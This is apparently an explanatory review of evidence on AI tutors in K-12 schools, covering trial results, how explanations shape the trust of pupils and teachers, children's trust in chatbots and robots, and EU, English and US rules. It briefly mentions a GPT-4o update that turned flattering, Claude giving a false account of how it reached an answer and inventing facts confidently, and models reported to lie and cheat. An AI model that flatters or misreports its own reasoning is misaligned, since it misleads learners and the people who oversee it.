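Few studies offer school leaders evidence of this quality. AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University, drew on a collection of 1,686 papers about AI in education. By November, the reviewers had found strong evidence of cause and effect in only 52 of them, or about 3%. Many of the others addressed different questions, such as how teachers feel about AI, so the figure doesn't mean that 97% of the research is bad. The reviewers may also have missed some studies because they used a language model for the first round of screening.

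Many of the 52 studies are on university students, and only five of the newly added studies of student tools took place in American schools. Walker and colleagues conclude that AI looks more promising when it helps students understand material than when it does the work for them, although neither use helps consistently. They found no evidence yet on whether any gains last long term.

Several trials in 2026 were much larger than the British one, and their results differ:

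| Tutor and place | Pupils | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Guided Learning, Sierra Leone | 1,423 pupils in grades 7 and 8, for eight weeks | Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
| Khanmigo, Tennessee | Pupils who were behind in maths at 18 middle schools, over two years | Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year |
| NUMI, Tennessee | More than 6,000 middle school pupils, in one class with a test a week later | No clear overall gain |

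A standard deviation measures how spread out pupils' scores are. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the class to ahead of about 60% of it, while a gain of 0.07 would move the same pupil ahead of about 53%.

The Sierra Leone result is the most impressive, but Google helped to run that trial too. The trial compared ordinary teaching with new lessons in which pupils worked in pairs and teachers set objectives and led discussions. These changes may have helped as much as the AI did.

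Pupils using Khanmigo gained about as much as Oreopoulos and Low would have expected from Khan Academy's exercises without AI. Nearly every pupil tried the tutor, but the typical pupil wrote to it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Eedi's website opened a chat automatically after each mistake, so the British trial provides little evidence about pupils who have to ask for help.

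Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, gave every pupil the same practice program, NUMI, but switched on its AI tutor for only some of them. This isolates the AI's contribution better than the other two trials do. Pupils with the tutor worked more slowly but recovered better from mistakes. A week later they scored about three percentage points higher on the first type of exercise they had practised, a marginally significant difference. This gain appeared only when the program had made pupils get three questions right in a row before moving on.

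The newest British result is less favourable than the LearnLM trial's. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* reports that teaching maths with AI was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) adds that one tool struggled to give good feedback. It also reports that the government plans to provide AI tutors for disadvantaged pupils, although researchers call the evidence "lacking".

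These findings don't necessarily contradict each other, because the tutors, pupils and comparisons were different. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two studies by one researcher. An AI tutor engaged middle school pupils and may have helped them with maths, while a different AI assistant made college students less engaged and lowered their grades. A good result for one product is therefore weak evidence for another, even if both are called AI tutors.

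Eedi began a second trial in spring 2026 with 1,525 pupils in ten schools. Each pupil gets the same kind of help throughout and takes an independent maths test at the end, which fixes two weaknesses of the first trial. But Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026) says human tutors will again supervise the AI's messages, so the trial can't show what happens without that supervision. Eedi promised results for the summer, but none appear to have been published by early December.

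The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* announces three more trials in English secondary schools for 2027. In one, Year 9 pupils will use Gemini's Guided Learning for maths homework, which is closer to how a child would use a chatbot alone.

### When the supplier changes the model

The LearnLM trial tested one version of the model, built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, with one set of instructions. By the time the results came out, Google had built LearnLM's teaching abilities into its main Gemini models. The LearnLM Team advise anyone who wants to repeat the trial to use Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the trial did not test.

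The new model may well be a better tutor, but nobody can tell from its weights how it will reply to a confused 13-year-old. An OpenAI update that made GPT-4o overly flattering passed the company's own tests, so a supplier's assurance isn't enough to show that a new version is better.

Changes that don't alter the weights can matter just as much. GPT Base and GPT Tutor ran on the same model, yet GPT Base set pupils back and GPT Tutor largely didn't. A supplier could make GPT Tutor more like GPT Base by editing its instructions so that it gives answers more readily, and pupils might even prefer it that way.

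On 29 January 2026, during the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy made Khanmigo's chat window open by itself instead of waiting for a click. To find out whether this made a difference, Oreopoulos and Low needed records of pupils' messages from before and after the change. They found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to Khanmigo.

Some of the old evidence still applies after an update. The finding that pupils learn little from a tutor that hands them answers is partly about pupils, so it will probably hold for the next model too. The record of clean messages is much less likely to carry over. If the new version behaves differently, the old version's 3,617 messages no longer count towards its safety record. After 300 clean messages from the new version, the upper limit on its rate of serious errors would still be one in 100.

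Schools or suppliers can repeat part of the testing cheaply by trying each new version of the tutor on the same saved messages from pupils, as New Mexico could with recordings for Amira. A few hundred messages would reveal a common fault, such as giving away answers, but not a rare one. Each saved chat tests only the tutor's next reply, because the pupil would have responded differently to a different message.

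Only another trial can show whether pupils still learn as much, but it doesn't have to take years. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes four-week trials of Medly, an AI science tutor, that teachers ran in English secondary schools. Pupils took a 30-minute test, an online platform randomly selected who got access to Medly, and all of them took another test at the end. Teachers could repeat such a trial after a major update, as long as the supplier tells them about it and keeps the version fixed for the four weeks.

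## How explanations affect the trust of teachers and children

A trial can show how reliable an AI tutor is on average, but a pupil or teacher looking at one answer usually has only the accompanying explanation to judge it by. Ideally, that explanation would help them decide whether to accept the answer. Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is. An explanation that makes people more willing to accept every answer, right or wrong, increases their trust without calibrating it.

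### Explanations for wrong answers

The best evidence comes from adults. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 Americans eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", which participants believed was a system like ChatGPT. The researchers had prepared all the answers beforehand, using real chatbots, and made half of them wrong without telling participants which ones. They also varied whether an answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

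The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed more with wrong answers than right ones in the first row because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong ones by 4.6, and the researchers report no significant difference between the two increases. People who read an explanation for a wrong answer were also more confident, and only 27.6% of them wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 65.3% of those who saw the answer alone. That drop would matter in a classroom, where a follow-up question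 may expose the mistake.

Agreeing more often still pays if the system is usually right. With Theta right half the time, people who saw only an explanation answered 47.7% of the questions correctly, and people who saw only sources 52.6%. If they had behaved the same way with a system that was right 90% of the time, the order would have reversed:

```
explanation only: 0.9 × 78.2 + 0.1 × 17.2 ≈ 72.1% correct
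sources only:     0.9 × 73.4 + 0.1 × 31.8 ≈ 69.2% correct
```

The figures 17.2 and 31.8 are the percentages of people who rejected Theta's wrong answers. So explanations can improve results while leaving people worse at catching mistakes.

Sources were better for calibration, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but opened none. Some of that gap may be because careful people click more. The links were also real and mostly accurate, which a chatbot's links sometimes aren't.

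Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share about half. Contradictions like this lowered agreement with the wrong answers from 83.3% to 69.7%, but most people still accepted an answer even when its own explanation disproved it.

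Before this experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine of them thought its explanations were at least somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. Step-by-step working, of the kind chatbots give for maths, helped convince them. Claude's account of carrying the 1 also looked like step-by-step working, but it was a false account of how Claude had reached its answer.

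### When an explanation is easy to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggested that many earlier experiments had found no benefit from explanations because people often don't check an explanation when checking it takes as much effort as doing the task.

They tested this by asking participants which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

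Highlighting the route made no clear difference on small and medium mazes. On the largest, which measured 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the highlighted route accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information but didn't help, because the reader still had to trace them through the maze. In a follow-up with 15 people, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

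The highlighted route let people check an answer quickly instead of doing a long search, since anyone can see a line crossing a wall. Readers can't check a paragraph about the water in skin and lungs as easily unless they already know the figures. The maze experiment also favored explanations in one way, because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw, whereas a chatbot can give a wrong answer with an explanation that looks flawless.

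Some schoolwork is as easy to check as the highlighted maze. If a tutor says that the solution of 3x + 5 = 17 is x = 4, the pupil can put 4 back into the equation and get 12 + 5 = 17, without having to trust the tutor. If the tutor says that the second paragraph of an essay makes a claim without an example, the pupil can check that almost as easily. But if the tutor says that the essay "lacks maturity", the pupil doesn't know what to look for.

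### An adviser that is always wrong

People can also learn how far to trust a system from its past answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 two-option questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that argued for one of the options. In the early conversations, the chatbot always argued for the right option with some participants and always for the wrong one with others.

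When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people followed the chatbot with the good record 67% of the time and the one with the bad record 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the chatbot that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and the one that had always been right 38% of the time. The researchers treat these two as equally persuasive.

The participants calibrated their trust quite well when someone told them the answers, but hardly at all otherwise. A maths website with an answer key gives pupils this kind of feedback, but a pupil who asks a chatbot at home why the First World War began may never find out whether the answer was any good.

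### Teachers and recommended exercises

A teacher knows the subject and often the child, so an explanation should be easier for a teacher to check. Much educational software makes recommendations to teachers, such as which exercise a pupil should do next. Feldman-Maggor, Cukurova and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Explainable AI on Teachers’ Trust and Acceptance*, studied what happens when such software explains its recommendations. They note that schools won't adopt the software unless teachers trust it, yet little is known about how that trust forms and lasts. They propose a model of teachers' trust, based on a general 2015 model of trust in automation, that connects explanations, how well teachers understand the system, and how their trust changes over time.

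Their subtitle refers to "the power of domain-specific explanations", meaning explanations in terms of the subject. Suppose a program recommends an exercise on ratios to a girl. Her teacher learns very little from "Predicted success 71%", but can compare "She simplifies fractions correctly but adds the same number to both sides of a ratio" with her last homework. The second explanation has the same advantage as the highlighted maze, provided it accurately describes the girl's work.

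However, teachers can trust and accept recommendations more without getting better at telling good ones from bad. To test whether explanations help them do this, researchers would have to include some bad recommendations and count how many of the bad ones teachers reject with and without an explanation, as Kim and colleagues did with Theta's wrong answers.

In *What Explains Teachers’ Trust in AI in Education Across Six Countries?*, Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues treat trust as a teacher's willingness to accept some vulnerability, which depends on the benefits teachers expect and their concerns about the technology. If they are right, a reassuring explanation could increase trust by easing those concerns, even if the AI's recommendations did not improve.

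Teachers and pupils may need different explanations. *Designing Visual Explanations and Learner Controls to Engage Adolescents* (2024) tested explanations of why a platform had recommended particular exercises. These could be useful to teachers but did not always meet teenagers' needs. The teenagers responded better to "what-if" explanations, which they found motivating. The paper describes these findings as preliminary.

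Teachers may also be more careful than their students. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* reports a survey in which teachers were more likely than college-age adults to say they would check generative AI's output. But saying so is weak evidence that they do it, and a teacher with 30 recommendations to approve before the bell has little time to check.

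### What children think a chatbot is

Few experiments have tested children with chatbots, and most of those are small. In *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026) introduced 37 American children aged 6 to 10 to a "SmartBot" that wrote a story and made a picture of a dog while the children watched. The researchers then asked them about the SmartBot and about a human teacher, Ms. Shelby.

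All but two of the 37 children said the SmartBot was not alive. About half said it could think for itself and make decisions, and eight said it had feelings. On average, the children considered the SmartBot about as able to think and choose as Ms. Shelby, but much less able to feel. Only eight said it always gave correct information. The researchers found no clear difference between younger and older children, but with only 37 children they could easily have missed a modest one.

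The same children could not tell which texts and pictures came from the SmartBot. They were right 49% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Adults were right 59% of the time. A child who knows that AI makes mistakes can't apply that knowledge to a text without knowing that AI wrote it.

*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes pupils who built their own chatbots. Middle school pupils trusted their chatbots more than the researchers' design quality scores justified, while high school pupils' trust was more conditional and matched the scores better. Some children judged a chatbot trustworthy because it did the job they had built it for, whether or not its answers were correct. The two school groups also had different lessons and schedules, so age may not explain the difference in trust.

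### Younger children, voice assistants and robots

The evidence on children under six comes mainly from studies of robots and voice assistants such as Alexa. In *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked children aged 4 to 6 whom they would ask about things like how fish breathe underwater. In one experiment, 143 children chose between a voice assistant and another child. In a second, 167 children chose between the assistant and a teacher. The children preferred the assistant in both experiments.

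The children then heard one explanation from the teacher and one from the assistant, and picked the one they liked. One was a real explanation, such as that electricity flows when a circuit is complete. The other was circular, such as that the lights turn on because the switch is on and gives us light. Children still tended to favour the assistant. When the teacher gave the real explanations and the assistant gave the circular ones, the children were evenly split on which was better at answering science questions. Six-year-olds leaned towards the teacher more than four-year-olds did.

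Haber and colleagues conclude that young children seem to ignore the quality of a voice assistant's explanations. Their second experiment only partly supports this, because more children sided with the assistant when it gave the real explanations. The set-up also favoured the assistant, which was whichever one the child knew best, while the teacher was a stranger in a picture. The result may not hold for a child's own teacher.

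The robot studies give better evidence on whether children stop trusting a machine that has made mistakes. Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, used data from 2017 and 2018 on 120 children in Singapore aged 3 to 5. Each child watched either a robot or a person name familiar objects, correctly or incorrectly, and then heard the same robot or person name unfamiliar ones. When the source had been wrong, younger children were more willing to accept new names from a person than from a robot. Older children showed no such difference.

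Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026), in *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*, found a similar change with age. Three-year-olds hesitated to follow an accurate robot over an inaccurate person, but five-year-olds followed whichever had been accurate. In *The Minds That Matter*, a 2025 robot study, children began at about seven and a half to prefer a robot with a "mind" to one with a "heart" for factual questions, but showed no such preference on a social task.

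According to *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, older children trusted a robot less than younger children or adults did, and became more sceptical after it made errors. They kept their trust for longer if the robot apologised, but an apology from a person did not have this effect.

Losing trust too easily is also a failure of calibration. Ragone, Buono and colleagues (2026) warn in *Do Children Trust AI, and Should They?* that a child may give up on a helpful AI tool after one error. They have developed a questionnaire for children because existing ones, written for adults, use language and reasoning that don't suit children.

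Together, the robot studies suggest that by about age five, many children use accuracy to decide whom to believe. A preschooler who hears a robot call a ball a shoe knows at once that it is wrong, but a tutor's mistakes are harder for the child to notice because they are usually about something the child has not learned yet.

### Why learners miss a tutor's mistakes

*Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested how often learners notice a chatbot's errors. The researchers built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and planted factual errors in some of its answers. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, had an online textbook and could search the internet. Every answer had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers paid participants a small bonus for using it.

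Learners had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting a chatbot's error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those who didn't. The gap is very large, though the study was not a fully randomised experiment.

The learners' own accounts help explain this. Many checked an answer only if it conflicted with something they already believed, and others assumed that the chatbot knew better. Beginners have few beliefs about a subject, so the people who most needed a tutor were often the least able to check its answers. People who knew less about statistics lost more from the errors, and non-native English speakers were less likely to report them.

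Well-written errors are especially hard to catch. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) distinguished two kinds of mistake in AI feedback on statistics exams. A student who wrote "30 cents" and lost credit because the program required "0.30 Euro" would be annoyed but know something was wrong. A fluent but false explanation of a concept could "silently" teach the student the wrong idea.

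In *From initial trust to critical reconstruction*, a 2026 interview study of upper secondary science students, 16 of the 21 said they initially trusted AI answers because they sounded fluent and technical. One student accepted them because "I don't have any prior knowledge to tell if it's wrong". Students who were more confident in science were less likely to do this. *AI just keeps guessing* (2025) cites earlier work in which children accepted ChatGPT's wrong answer to a multiplication problem because the steps looked logical. They could have checked the answer with a calculator, but the neat layout seems to have made checking feel unnecessary.

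A low number of complaints is poor evidence that an AI tutor is accurate. An unchecked LearnLM might send about 340 wrong messages a year to a school of 1,000 pupils. If pupils reported 15% of them, the school would hear about roughly 50 and miss the other 290. The real share reported could be higher, because a Chinese word in an English sentence is easier to spot than a planted error in statistics. It could also be lower, because few schools pay pupils to report mistakes.

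Tiffany Li, who led the chatbot study, suggests keeping such tools away from pupils who are new to a topic and using them later, for revision. This makes sense where a tutor is unreliable, but those pupils may also need the most help.

### Teachers are black boxes too

One objection to this concern is that schools have always relied on black boxes. Nobody can look inside a teacher's brain to find out why an essay got a 3. The teacher will give a reason if asked, but people often misreport their own reasons without knowing it. If parents accept this from a teacher, it seems unfair to demand a full explanation from a program, which is easier to study than a teacher.

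Trust doesn't have to depend on knowing how a decision was reached. Parents have other grounds for trusting a teacher, who has trained for the job, has a record that other people know about, and has to answer for mistakes. Other adults also have a fair idea of what those mistakes will be. An AI system can have some of the same grounds for trust, though often in a different form.

A teaching qualification is informative partly because human abilities tend to occur together. Someone who can explain quadratic equations can almost certainly add fractions, and will notice if a child starts to cry. Language models are less consistent. LearnLM could guide a pupil skilfully through a misunderstanding and still accept 2 as the highest common factor of 6 and 9. A school can therefore infer less from a model's good exam result than from a person's. To compensate, the school or supplier can test how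 the model responds to a thousand typical pupil mistakes before a class uses it, which is a longer test than any applicant for a teaching post would accept.

A model can also build a record much faster than a teacher, because it talks to thousands of pupils and the software can save every word. But an update can make that record out of date overnight, whereas a teacher usually changes little over the summer holidays. The record has to include whether the answers were right, which was the information Jones and colleagues' participants needed. In their last experiment, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human ones 65%, and a good record increased trust in the AI more than in the humans. People may therefore trust an AI tutor too much after a few good lessons.

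A model's mistakes can also spread further than a teacher's. A teacher who misunderstands probability may mislead 150 pupils in a year, and another teacher may correct them the next year. A model that makes the same mistake can repeat it in every school that uses it. Once somebody notices the problem, a correction can reach all those schools just as quickly.

Answerability is the hardest of these to give to a program. A teacher who marks unfairly may face an angry parent and can eventually lose the job, but a chatbot has no job to lose. The robot study suggests that older children will be more patient with a chatbot if it apologises. That patience is reasonable with a person, because someone who is sorry usually tries to do better. A chatbot's apology doesn't change its weights, so it may make the same mistake in the next conversation. Only people can be answerable for it, such as a teacher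 who can overrule its marks and a supplier that has to investigate complaints.

*Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) notes that teaching staff also make errors, but they can recheck what they have said or ask the course instructor, which the AI assistants in the study could not do. Developers can partly address this by designing a tutor to pass doubtful questions to a teacher. It is harder to make the tutor identify which questions are doubtful, as Claude's confident invention about Karpathy shows.

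Finally, schools know how teachers go wrong. Markers get tired towards the end of a pile, and some are kinder to neat handwriting, so exam boards use second markers and hide pupils' names. AI systems make some mistakes that no teacher would, such as answering an English question in Russian, and a school that prepares only for human errors won't be looking for them. Testing can make some of these errors predictable. If a school learns that its AI tutor tends to agree with whatever answer a pupil suggests, it can tell pupils not to suggest one. Limiting what the tutor does also helps. A program that teaches only algebra, with ordinary software checking every answer, can make far fewer kinds of unexpected mistakes than a chatbot that will talk about anything.

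## What laws and school authorities ask builders to explain

A parent who doubts a school's software can sometimes turn to the law. In the European Union, people can demand an explanation of certain decisions about them, and builders will soon have to document the systems that schools use to judge pupils. England asks suppliers mainly for evidence and testing. In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States, New York City and Los Angeles, stopped many or all of their pupils from using generative AI, which writes text or makes pictures, on school devices.

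### Europe's high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its duties on systems with high-risk uses. Four of these uses are in education: admitting pupils or assigning them to schools, evaluating what they have learned, assessing what level of education they should receive, and detecting cheating in tests (Media and Learning, 2026). The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* explains that such systems can determine the course of a person's education and career, and that badly designed ones can perpetuate old patterns of discrimination.

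As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act requires the builder of a high-risk system to keep technical documents on its general logic, training data and testing. Article 13 also requires the builder to design the system so that the school can interpret its output, and to provide instructions that cover its accuracy and known limits. A builder can meet these requirements without explaining mechanistically how the system produces its output. For a reading test, the builder might write in the instructions that a score under 50 usually means a child needs extra help, that human scorers agreed with the program on 97% of words, and that they agreed less often when a child had a strong accent.

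Article 14, on human oversight, requires that someone at the school be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and understand its limits well enough to know when to do so. The Act mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. A warning about this may not help much, since most people in Kim and colleagues' experiment accepted wrong answers even when the explanations contradicted themselves. A teacher who can replay a child's recording is much better able to judge whether the output is wrong.

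The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed the duties for these uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. The AI Act has banned systems that infer pupils' emotions in schools since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the Act comes closest to what a parent questioning a single decision wants. It applies when a school or other organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the decision's main elements, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page.

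The school, not the company that built the system, owes this explanation. It has to explain its own decision, which is much easier than explaining a neural network. It could say that the program recommended a lower class mainly because of a reading score, and that the teacher agreed after hearing the child read. This would tell a parent whether anyone had used their own judgement, which is often the most useful thing to know.

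The article leaves open how much the school must explain when the program's score is the main element. "She scored 48" may be a true account of the decision, but it gives the parent little basis for challenging it. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. On that reading, the school would have to find out from the builder what lowered the score.

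It is unclear whether the right exists yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and the postponement covers only certain sections, as the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows. Article 86 is outside those sections, so formally it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that makes a system high-risk is postponed. A school could argue that no system counts as high-risk before December 2027. A parent could reply that Article 86 refers to systems listed in an annex, and that list already exists. Even if the parent is right, the school may have to answer without the builder's instructions, which are not due for another year.

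### A refused phone contract

Europeans also have an older right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Lawyers argued for years about what that phrase meant. According to AlgoSoc, Advocate General Pikamäe, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, interpreted it in an opinion as including both the method of calculation and the reasons for a particular result.

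The Court settled much of the argument on 27 February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the agency's automated check had found her not creditworthy enough. She wanted to know why, and the agency said its method was a trade secret.

The judges ruled that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. If the agency believed an answer would reveal a trade secret, it had to give the information to a court or data protection authority, which would decide how much she could see.

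The ruling helps people who use black boxes because it doesn't require anyone to explain a model's inner workings. A company that gave a parent all 2.8 trillion of Kimi K3's parameters would have disclosed the whole model but still not met the ruling's standard. The Court instead suggested a behavioural test, which a builder can run even if nobody understands the network.

The word "actually" sets a stricter requirement. A supplier's language model will always produce a reason for a decision when asked, but that reason could be as clear and as false as Claude's account of carrying the 1. A supplier that passed it on without testing it could give a parent the kind of answer the Court ruled out.

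Changing the input also works better for some systems than for others. A credit check uses a short list of facts, such as age and income, and a computer can vary each one. An essay can be changed in endless ways, and finding that two more examples would have raised its mark from 3 to 4 shows only the effect of that change on that essay.

The GDPR's other limitation is that it covers only decisions a computer makes alone, whereas in schools a teacher usually approves them. The Court narrowed this gap in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A teacher who approves 30 recommendations without looking at them may be in much the same position as that lender. Article 86 avoids the problem because it covers decisions that people base on a system's output. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but White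 & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says these are still under negotiation.

### Whether a chatbot tutor counts as high-risk

An ordinary chatbot that helps with homework is probably not a high-risk system under the AI Act, but the answer depends on what the school does with its output. The Commission's examples show where it would draw the line:

| System | High-risk? |
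|---|---|
| Learning assistant whose reports help a teacher decide final grades | Yes |
| Tool that recommends a beginner, intermediate or advanced class to teachers | Yes |
| Reading tool that gives feedback only to the learner | No |
| Language app that pupils choose to use, with no certificate at the end | No |
| Program that checks homework for plagiarism | No |

The same neural network could power all of these. A reading program might be exempt when a child practises with it but high-risk when a teacher uses its scores to assign children to classes.

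A tutor that the school requires, and that chooses each pupil's next exercise but never reports a mark, is harder to classify. The Act's list includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes even when the results only "steer the learning process", which fairly describes such a tutor. Yet the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) include among their exempt examples a learning companion that adjusts the material and pace for each pupil with a condition such as dyslexia. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

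Teachers can also change a system's status by using it for something its builder never intended. If a school makes a general chatbot its official essay marker, the school may count as the builder under the Act and take on the builder's duties. It would then have to document the training data of a model whose inner workings it has never seen.

The Act's transparency rules in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They require the builders of nearly every chatbot tutor to make sure that people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. They do not give pupils a right to know how the chatbot arrived at an answer.

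### England's standards for suppliers

England's Department for Education has focused on AI products as a whole rather than on individual decisions. Its *Generative AI* product safety standards, last updated on 19 January 2026, are guidance for companies that sell generative AI to schools. The standards refer to several laws but are not law themselves, and schools can use them to decide what to buy.

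Suppliers should state who a product is for and which subject it teaches, and back up any claims with "robust and transparent evidence". They should test it with a realistic range of users, test each new version before release, assess its risks and set up a formal complaints process. They should also publish their policies on AI safety decisions and a plan for monitoring the product's effect on children's development.

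Many of the standards cover behaviour that a school can check for itself. A tutor should start with hints and give a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt. GPT Tutor was designed in a similar way, and it largely avoided the harm that the ordinary chatbot did in the Turkish experiment. A tutor should also not flatter pupils, show unjustified confidence, or use phrases like "I think", which could suggest that it is a person.

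One sentence seems to require much more. Suppliers should show that a product's operations and decision-making processes are "understandable and accessible to government agencies and users". No company selling a tutor built on a large language model could meet this requirement literally, because nobody understands how such a model makes its decisions. But the detailed expectations under it are only a risk assessment, a complaints procedure and published policies. The department probably wants clear documents about the product, and it would help suppliers if the department said so. It is working with the University of Oxford to collect practical examples of the standards, according to the university's *Call for Submissions*.

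The standards are also vague about how good a product has to be. Testing should be "sufficient", and the product should "consistently perform as intended". LearnLM made five known factual errors in 3,617 drafts, which a supplier could call consistent enough and a parent could dispute. A school comparing two tutors should ask both suppliers how many errors were found, how many messages were checked and who checked them.

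### New York and Los Angeles

On 2 September 2026, New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced a one-year moratorium on the use of generative AI by pupils from classes for two-year-olds up to eighth grade. It covers nearly 600,000 pupils, about two-thirds of the city's total, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). High schools may try five approved programs with up to 50,000 pupils, under a teacher's supervision. There are exceptions for pupils with disabilities and those learning English.

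Most of the city's reasons were about learning. In the NYC Mayor's Office's transcript, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026), Mamdani said that children need teachers, human connection and the chance to struggle with hard problems. He also objected to companies profiting from pupils' data, and said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits children this young, apart from research the companies had sponsored. That was a slight exaggeration, because trials of Khanmigo and NUMI in Tennessee middle schools found some gains, though they were small and, for Khanmigo, hard to attribute to the AI.

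Opacity was at most a minor reason for the policy. The schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, came closest to citing it when he said he did not want technologies in classrooms where "our parents and our educators do not understand them". He added that "we don't understand what they're doing and what information they're collecting". This sounds more like a complaint about secretive suppliers and unfamiliar products than about neural networks that even their builders can't explain. A state legislator, Jo Anne Simon, supported the policy by citing a report of AI models that had learned to lie and cheat. Schools would have that worry about models' behavior even if researchers could trace every step behind it.

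The city is also switching off the AI in about 38 products it had allowed, including Amira. This is puzzling because the policy covers only generative AI, and New Mexico's education department says Amira is not a chatbot or a large language model. The city may have been thinking of a different part of the product, since a council member complained about children "talking into AI programs to learn how to read", but it has not explained the decision in detail.

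Los Angeles went further the same week, blocking generative AI on the district's laptops and tablets for all of its pupils, about 378,000 (Dale, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*). Until then, pupils aged 13 or over could use approved tools after a lesson on digital citizenship. Blume (2026), in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*, writes that senior administrators imposed the block on their own authority, in the spirit of a June vote to limit screen time, and that school board members learned of it at a committee meeting. The chief academic officer called AI "an emerging technology" and said the district wanted to keep teaching and learning at the centre of its decisions. A spokesperson told K-12 Dive that the restrictions would last while the district reviewed instructional use and safeguards, and none of these officials mentioned that AI is hard to explain.

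### Objections to the bans

Critics attacked the New York policy from both sides. *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use* (Klein, 2026) quotes Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education nonprofit Digital Promise, calling it a "knee-jerk reaction". He argues that richer children will learn to use AI at home while poorer ones fall behind. Kelly Clancy, who leads a parents' group that wants more caution, thinks the policy is too weak because the screen-time limits after second grade are only recommendations and high school pupils will be "guinea pigs". The head of the National Parents Union complained that the city had promised parents a voice and then handed them a finished policy.

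Dora Palfi argues that blocks only move the use of AI to where adults can't see it (Palfi (2026), in *I've visited school districts from Tennessee to NYC*). In a Tennessee district that had blocked ChatGPT, Palfi got around the block in moments by switching to mobile data. Palfi's company has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells schools a supervised way to use AI, but the Los Angeles block does cover a pupil's own phone only when the pupil logs in with a school account. The objection is stronger for teenagers than for six-year-olds, who mostly don't have phones.

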